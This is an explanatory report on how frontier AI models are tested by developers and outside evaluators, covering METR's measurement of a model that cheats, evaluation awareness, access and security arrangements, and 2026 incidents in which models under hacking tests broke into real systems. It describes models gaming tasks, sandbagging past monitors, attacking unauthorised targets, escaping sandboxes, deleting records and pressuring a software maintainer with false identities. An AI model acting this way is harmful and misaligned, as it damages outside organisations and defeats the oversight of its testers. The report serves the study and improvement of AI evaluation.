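| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are typical of what the model can do |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding a loophole shows the same ability as doing the task |

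Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It cheats in five, and in the other five it succeeds twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 40% if they exclude the attempts with cheating (two of five), and 70% if they count cheating as success.

None of the three assumptions is safe. A model may cheat on tasks it could have solved because cheating is quicker, in which case the usual rule underestimates its ability. If it cheats mainly when stuck, excluding those attempts removes mostly failures and makes it look too capable. In Sol's case, excluding them also left METR without any data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far outside the range METR can measure. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much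 its testers couldn’t measure it*. All three figures also depend on METR having found the cheating.

METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This method is reasonable for a model that follows the trend, but it is most likely to go wrong when a model's ability jumps suddenly.

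To repair such a test, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, and a capable model might find new loopholes. Clearer instructions could also reduce cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But the new results would not be strictly comparable with those of older models tested under the old instructions.

### When the model suspects a test

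Testers measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, or by asking it to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research.

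In these scenarios, a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the assistant's commands. It can go back and try a different approach if the assistant shows suspicion, so one rollout can have several branches. The assistant might mention a test in an early branch but not in the last one, so Souly and colleagues report separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average over all branches.

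The table combines their results for two Claude models with figures from the Astra card.

| Test | Model | Runs in which the model mentioned a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, sabotage scenarios with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% |
| AISI, sabotage scenarios with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 17.1% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
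| Apollo Research, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Only rates from the same test are comparable, because some situations raise more suspicion than others. OpenAI's simulation continued real tasks from its own staff, while Apollo designed its scenarios to tempt the model into deception or sabotage.

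Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested, because it may behave well only for that reason. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, 300 runs have only a 5% chance of showing no harm (0.99^300). If it is suspicious in half of them, only 150 runs are informative and the chance rises to 22%, so testers would need 600 runs for the same assurance. If it is always suspicious, no number of runs would help. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, both because of this problem and because it had only three days for testing.

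One remedy is to exclude the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Voiced suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down. Astra also controls its written reasoning better than Sol. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how the text should look 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. If models mention tests less often in future, it may be because they write less about their suspicions, not because they have fewer.

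Another remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues modelled their scaffold closely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran it on ordinary tasks taken from AISI's own use of the product. The most accurate model could identify which of two transcripts came from a test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the tasks offered opportunities for sabotage, the models could still tell the test transcripts from real ones. Realistic software doesn't help if the task looks suspicious, and this is hard to avoid in a sabotage test because the task has to make sabotage possible.

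Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged that they were simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking harmful actions.

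OpenAI suggests that tests should be treated much like contaminated ones if the model reasons about its graders or monitors. It also looks for "oversight gaming", where that reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour the test was measuring. A second model judges this from the written reasoning, so the judgement can't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour. Low capability scores can also be misleading, because models told to underperform can do so without being reliably detected.

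Sol's cheating was easy to see and OpenAI reported it, so METR thinks more worrying tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR might be more concerned if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It says outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell this apart from real improvement.

### The cost of keeping tests in working order

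A broad test programme faces these problems for every capability and risk it covers. Suppose it has 50 test sets of 100 tasks, and each set lasts 18 months before models saturate it. The developer then needs about 33 new sets a year. If three experts each spend an hour checking every new task, at $100 an hour, checking costs $30,000 per set and about $1 million a year. Writing the tasks would cost extra. Running all 50 sets once would cost only $9,200 at HAL's average price of $1.84 per rollout.

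Testers can save money by checking the tasks most likely to be faulty. If the best model fails 30 of the 100 tasks, they could examine those 30 and a random ten that it passed, which would cut the annual bill to about $400,000. They need the ten to catch lenient scoring and cheating, which they would miss if they checked only failures. AI can also do some of the work. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers had to review only 39% of the tasks because of the automated filter. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with members of its benchmarking team, also discusses how AI can help build new tests faster.

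If nobody maintains a test set, the results still include a score for that dimension, and readers will assume that someone has measured it. A nearly saturated test can be just as misleading. In OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. But in Gray Swan's test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was still 8.5%. A developer that had run only the first test would probably have considered the problem solved.

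A developer could guard against this by publishing, for every dimension, when someone last checked the tasks and how far the best model's score is below the maximum. If a dimension has no working test, it would be better to report it as unmeasured, much as METR did when it published three time horizons for Sol and endorsed none of them.

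## How do developers and outside testers divide the work?

One organisation would struggle to build, check and run good tests for every capability and risk. Developers do most of the work themselves and bring in outside testers for a few areas. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model's health advice, factual accuracy, resistance to jailbreaks and behaviour towards teenagers, among many other things. Outside organisations focused on hacking, biology, prompt injection and deception.

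The table shows who usually tests what. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI.

| Tester | Kind of organisation | Main subjects | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Company | Nearly every dimension | Most of the tests in the Astra card |
| Irregular | Company | Hacking | GPT-6 Astra |
| Gray Swan | Company | Attacks on safeguards | Prompt injection tests of GPT-6 Astra |
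| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| METR | Non-profit | Autonomous work and AI research | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra |
| UK AISI | Government | Hacking, chemistry, biology, safeguards, alignment | Simulated hacking exercises for GPT-6 Astra |
| US CAISI | Government | Risks to national security | Claude Opus 4.6 |

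### Why some tests stay in-house and others don't

Many tests depend on material that only the developer has. OpenAI based some of its safety tests on difficult conversations with real users, and it tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users reported a mistake. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave as a coding agent, it used past tasks from its own staff. An outsider could run these tests only if OpenAI shared private conversations and its own code.

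Developers can also repeat automated tests on every new snapshot, while an outside tester often gets one or two snapshots shortly before release. Each additional organisation with access to a dangerous model is another place it could leak from. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra and monitors all use of the model with tools, including during its own tests.

Outside testers are most useful where the necessary skills are rare. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, grouped by how hard Irregular expected them to be. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Building such a set requires people who could break into the systems, and few developers need enough of these sets to keep a large team busy.

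A specialist can also spread the cost over several customers. If each of the 226 challenges cost $2,000 to build, the whole set would cost $452,000. If the specialist used the set to test 20 models from several developers, the cost would be $22,600 per model. A developer that built the same set to test four of its own models would pay $113,000 per model.

A company without access to classified information about weapons can't write a test based on it, and might not recognise it in a model's answer. Government institutes are better placed to do both. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report, for the British defence institute RUSI, had financial support from Google.

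An institute that works with several developers can also compare them. Hurel and colleagues write that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The UK government's summary of this work, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that safeguards were improving but that AISI could get past them in every system it tested. The strength of these safeguards varied between companies, which no developer could have found out by testing only its own models.

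The remaining reason to use outside testers is their independence. A developer wants to release its model, and its staff may overlook faults in tests they designed themselves. Hurel and colleagues think commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave even well-intentioned developers with blind spots.

### Checking, challenging and adding to the developer's work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, "robustness" means testing the developer's claims with different methods, and "supplementation" means adding skills or staff that the developer lacks.

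Outside testers can check a result by running the same test again. Because this is expensive, they mostly choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. The biology score that put Claude Opus 5 just above Anthropic's threshold would be a good candidate. A second run could expose a software error or show how much the score varies by chance. But it won't reveal whether the questions measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, so someone also has to examine the test's design.

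OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and modify. The company wanted to know whether a malicious user could make them dangerous in biology or hacking by training them further. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore gave reviewers its rollouts and details of its methods, and they spent several weeks recommending improvements. It changed the final experiment in response and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers could find weaknesses in the method, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiment as described.

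Two tests of Astra show why different methods matter. Both examined whether a model stuck on a hacking task will attack something outside it. In its own test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a separate internal service. Breaking into that service was much easier than solving the assigned problem, but it was not an authorised target. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems honestly.

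In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, by contrast, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 12% of samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. AISI had designed the exercises after other models attacked real open-source projects, so it was looking for a different kind of shortcut from the one OpenAI had planted.

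Neither OpenAI's 0% nor AISI's 12% is the rate to expect in ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covered only two planted services and can't show that Astra respects limits elsewhere. In AISI's exercises, Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. Still, someone who saw only OpenAI's result could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

OpenAI published both results in the same card, which is some evidence that developers don't hide unwelcome results from outside testers' work. The comparison doesn't show what happens to findings that never reach a card.

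When developers supplement their own tests, they often recruit experts for a particular question. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists and other specialists to try complete scenarios of their own with a helpful-only version of the model. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their scenarios were probably more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but experts may misjudge what a beginner would find difficult. A trial with real beginners would provide stronger evidence but cost much more.

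Irregular's tests both draw on skills that a developer may lack and provide a second measurement of hacking ability. According to the Forum, a model far below every dangerous threshold may need only a check of the developer's results, while a model near a threshold may need independent tests too. This is a sensible way to use limited time if the developer's own tests are good enough to show which models are near a threshold.

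### How long do outside testers get?

The blogger miclchen collected the testing times that companies and testers have published in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so the entries are less reliable than the documents they quote. The table combines some of these entries with OpenAI's figures for Astra and METR's for Opus 5.5. The last column compares each period with the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, counting a week as five business days.

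| Model | Release | Tester | Time | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 25% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | About 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | About 25% |
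| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | About 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 15% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 50% |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the code calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The code dates from July 2025, after the release of GPT-4.5. Because it says "most", a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, also says 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially new system.

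The table can't show whether testing times are getting shorter, because the testers had different jobs and many companies publish no times at all. Some periods also measure how long testers had access to a model, not how long they worked on it. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch but may not have had the full week for testing. Anthropic described the arrangement as fairly short notice.

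Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that three weeks or less is usually enough for outside testers to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but seldom enough to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. The results of such short evaluations are therefore more likely to underestimate what the model can do.

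Outside testers can be limited by the time they have for analysis as well as by computing speed. Astra occasionally falsified data labels in 10,000 of Apollo's runs. Apollo did another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and found no falsified labels. By the rule of three, that puts the rate under those conditions below about 0.015%. But Apollo still had doubts about its results, partly because Astra often suspected that it was being tested. More runs of the same task could not have removed those doubts, because Apollo needed time to find out how that suspicion affected Astra's behaviour.

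Limited access made the work even harder. Apollo had fast access to a version of Astra with visible reasoning for only two of the three days. It couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's suspicion of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

Apollo expected the experiments it needed to run on Claude Opus 4.6 to take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that its testing period was shorter than those dates suggest. A reader who sees Apollo's name in the model's system card could mistake its involvement for approval, although Apollo reached no verdict.

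AISI reported results for Astra, but when OpenAI published the card, AISI was still running experiments to find out how much Astra's attacks were due to its suspicion that the targets were simulated. AISI also warned that its tests covered only a small range of undesirable behaviour and could have missed other kinds.

Longer tests would need more testers, and developers would have to wait longer for results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, OpenAI published its card for Astra two days later, and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable. A tester that wanted 20 business days with each model before its release would have had to work on all three at once in the last week of August.

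### How much of the model can testers see?

In describing access, Charnock and colleagues consider time, what testers can do with the model, and what the developer tells them about it. They define three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read answers and reasoning, use earlier snapshots and a helpful-only version, switch off classifiers | Basic facts about training, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they work | Testers could misuse an unprotected model or leak ways around its safeguards |
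| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each token | Detailed test methods and settings | Token probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal calculations, examine its classifiers directly | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model or, in the worst case, steal it |

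The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before users start typing. Testers need to know it, since a model may fail a dangerous task only because those instructions forbid it.

Grey-box access can reduce the number of attempts a tester needs, for example by revealing token probabilities. Suppose a model must answer A for a safe action or B for a harmful one, and has a 0.1% chance of answering B. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once, while one who sees the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after one attempt. Reading the probabilities works less well when the harm comes from a long series of actions, or when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning can differ each time.

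With white-box access, testers could look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal calculations without relying on what it writes. This could help them detect sandbagging, which a monitor that read Astra's reasoning mostly missed. Researchers have found white-box methods useful on open models, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed one. It is therefore uncertain how well they would work on a model like Astra.

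Information from the developer matters even when testers have only black-box access. When cheating made its estimate of Sol's abilities unreliable, METR relied partly on other results that OpenAI had shared. Sometimes a developer shares only a yes-or-no statement. In one case that Charnock and colleagues mention, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. Such a statement reveals no secrets, but the tester can't check it.

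### How serious are the security risks?

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks when they share a model with outsiders. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, after which the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network. A developer can't recall a leaked model, so anyone who has a copy can keep using it and remove its safeguards.

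Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts to rate how much each type of access contributes to different threats. The table shows some of their ratings.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
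| Changing the model's internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Black-box access has a medium rating for theft because someone could collect a huge number of answers and train an imitation on them. Its high rating for getting past safeguards is partly unavoidable, since many testers are there to look for jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical, so the ratings are more useful for choosing precautions than for estimating how often something will go wrong.

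Researchers also disagree about how risky fine-tuning is. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest type of access, while Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the access is arranged. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, the original doesn't change and the tester never holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Letting a tester edit the weights directly is far more dangerous, but both arrangements are in the same row of the table.

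Even the names of the access levels have no fixed meaning. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but move access to a model's full written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. A developer's promise of "black-box access" (AL1) therefore may or may not include that reasoning. It would be clearer for developers to list exactly what each tester receives.

Many precautions are already common in other industries. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or in a secure room at its offices. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each person did. Developers can also limit testers to the access each test needs. More advanced methods could let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think these methods still need to become more efficient for large computations.

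Developers can't simply replace one kind of access with another and expect an equally good test. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, for instance when token probabilities reduce the number of attempts testers need. But more documents are less helpful if testers don't have time to read them, and information about the training data doesn't let a black-box tester inspect the model's internal calculations.

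### Who pays, and who decides what becomes public?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or by covering their costs for using the model, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious reason to give a favourable verdict, but a tester that relies on the work may still want the company to invite it back.

External testers are also not always independent of the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI's outside testers included Microsoft's AI red team, which had more than 70 experts and worked on the model for several weeks. As miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Its staff may have done excellent work, but Microsoft would profit from a successful release.

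Confidentiality rules limit what outside testers can tell the public. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work a tester produces with them. Under those terms, a tester that found a serious danger before release would need OpenAI's written permission to publish it.

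Releasing the model lifts some of these restrictions, because whether a model counts as non-public depends on what is available on the proposed publication date. But the definition also covers individual versions, so results from a helpful-only version that OpenAI never releases could remain confidential after the main model is public. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts are illustrative, so a particular tester's terms may be better or worse.

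OpenAI has let METR, Apollo and Irregular publish their own reports after such reviews. Critical findings can also become public, as happened with METR's report on Sol's cheating. Outsiders can't know whether testers left anything out because they expected an objection.

Developers have legitimate reasons to review an outside tester's report before it is published. A report on a biology test might contain instructions that help someone make a pathogen, and a report on safeguards might show attackers how to defeat them. But a developer can remove dangerous details without controlling the conclusions. Contracts could let the developer delete hazardous information and trade secrets while guaranteeing the tester's right to publish its overall verdict, how much time it had, and what it couldn't test.

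### Goodwill and obligation

Critics object that outside testers depend too much on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. A developer can choose its testers, decide when they start and limit what they see. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found large differences between companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A tester that pushes hard for more time risks getting no access to the next model, even if the developer never threatens to withhold it.

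Developers and their defenders reply that more access weakens security and takes up time and staff. The security argument is strongest for white-box access, where a mistake could leak the whole model. It is a weaker reason to give black-box testers three days instead of 20. Hurel and colleagues rate lingering access as a medium risk because someone could gradually extract more information, but expiring accounts and monitoring reduce that risk.

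The time that testing takes is a harder problem, because a developer may lose customers if it delays a release for several weeks, and the model may change so much during that time that the early results no longer apply. Testers could use an early snapshot to design and debug their tests, then use the last days to run them on the final version. The developer would have to contact them sooner, but it would not need to delay the release by the full 20 business days.

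Outside testing also takes staff time, since someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and approve access. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each assessment and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything for every model. They conclude that developers could already provide AL2. This seems plausible for the access itself, because some companies have offered most of its elements separately. But even AL1, as they define it, includes at least 20 business days for testing, and none of the cases in the table of testing periods meets that minimum.

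The rules vary in how much they demand:

| Rule or arrangement | What it provides for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate dangerous capabilities, test under attack and assess systemic risks | Law |
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators get sufficient access, information, time and resources | Commitment by the companies that sign |
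| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access | Voluntary standard |
| CAISI's testing agreements, as Hurel and colleagues describe them | Developers let the US government test their models | Voluntary agreement |
| OpenAI's contracts with assessors | Confidentiality and approval of publications | Binding on the assessors who sign |

The European rules go furthest, but they are open to interpretation. The code specifies "appropriate" access but not which parts of the model a tester must be able to see. It also recognises different standards, from best practice to more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to their three levels, with AL1 as the minimum for companies that have signed the code. They accept that others may read it differently.

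A voluntary agreement can still lead to thorough testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. This information helps testers find faults that developers can fix before release, so developers have their own reason to share it. They have less reason to pay for a long test that might delay a product, so a binding minimum would make the most difference there.

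## What happened when tests reached real systems?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. All of these tests used environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI's models also broke into another company's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests, and models that AISI was testing took hostile actions against real people online.

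### How the Irregular tests went wrong

Irregular builds simulated company networks in which a model has to find a hidden flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, describes in detail one scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find its target.

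This was dangerous because the fictional name matched a real web domain, which Irregular had missed in its background check, and because the test machines had live internet access, although the prompt told the model they had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, but it had not used helpful-only versions of the models, so they still had their safety training.

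| Developer | Model | What happened | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked the company with the matching name in four runs, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | 30 July |
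| OpenAI | Not named | Broke into a real website with the target's name and used credentials it found | 4 August |
| Meta | Not named | Breached another organisation | Early August |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | September |
| Google | Gemini, version not named | Broke into three companies' systems | 18 September |

The discovery began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed a different incident in which its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents in six runs, and on 27 July it told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026).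 *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular told all the developers concerned.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, so the six made up about one in 23,500. But the review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the January incident with Opus 4.6 among the missed runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar severity.

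### Conflicting accounts and missing details

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says the developers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection could have been common to them all, but the matching name explains only some of them. For example, Mythos 5's malicious package had nothing to do with that name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that several incidents with one cause are still several incidents.

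Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, their dates, or the names of the people responsible for fixing each fault. A week before Irregular's report, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's disclosure six weeks later showed that it had. The Record also wrote that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the affected organisations, but Irregular wrote in its report that it made sure they were notified.

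The dates are also confusing. Constantin places the incidents in May, which fits Google's case but not Anthropic's cases, the earliest of which happened in January. On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the company had solved the problem on the day it happened. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, since models had by then been reaching real systems for months. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes him as calling the fix "actually very straightforward" and reports that he had still disclosed few technical details.

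Anthropic's account has changed too. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing it to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued to attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

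The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because the model continued its attack in most cases when Anthropic reran that transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure how well these rates apply to real systems, because the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

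### Two incidents without an outside vendor

The Hugging Face attack started in a test that OpenAI itself ran to measure its models' maximum hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the only connection out of the test environment led to an internal server from which agents could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get out, and then broke into Hugging Face. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four.

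OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. After investigating in August, METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

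One of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs), which took two of the actions. The other nine involved Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this independently, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left online. Giving agents internet access during tests can therefore make runs depend on one another, but the usual margins of error are valid only if runs are independent.

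| | Irregular's tests | Hugging Face incident | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | An outside company | The developer | A government institute |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Blocked, except through a package server | Open on purpose |
| How models got out | They used the open connection | They exploited an unknown flaw | They used the permitted connection |
| Time until the tester or developer noticed | Up to about seven months | About a week | At most three days |

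Tests could therefore reach real systems without being outsourced. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the cases had different causes but shared one failure: nobody was monitoring the tests. This slightly overstates the failure at AISI, where general security monitoring raised the alarm when data left through a network that hides its origin. But AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

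Outsourcing made the Irregular incidents more likely, because one company wrote the prompt and another set up the network, but the same mistake can happen inside a single company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's models also took advantage of faulty settings in its own test environments, though without compromising any outside system.

### Who should have caught the mistake?

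Irregular was responsible for setting up the network, but Anthropic could have checked it simply by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run. If the page loads, the environment isn't sealed and the prompt is wrong. Anthropic now wants its outside testers to verify the settings before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision.

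The developer also has to check the prompt it gives the model. Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems it could attack. The company now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false claim about the environment can mislead the model. An instruction applies whether the environment is real or simulated. There is some evidence that this would help. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

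Testers should also make sure the model can solve the task or give up. According to The Indian Express, Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks and scores the techniques a model tries. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards more extreme methods, although some agents also used such methods when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

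Both companies could have monitored the runs. Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews of sampled transcripts afterwards, and it admits that it neglected outside evaluations most. Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before it offered such tests.

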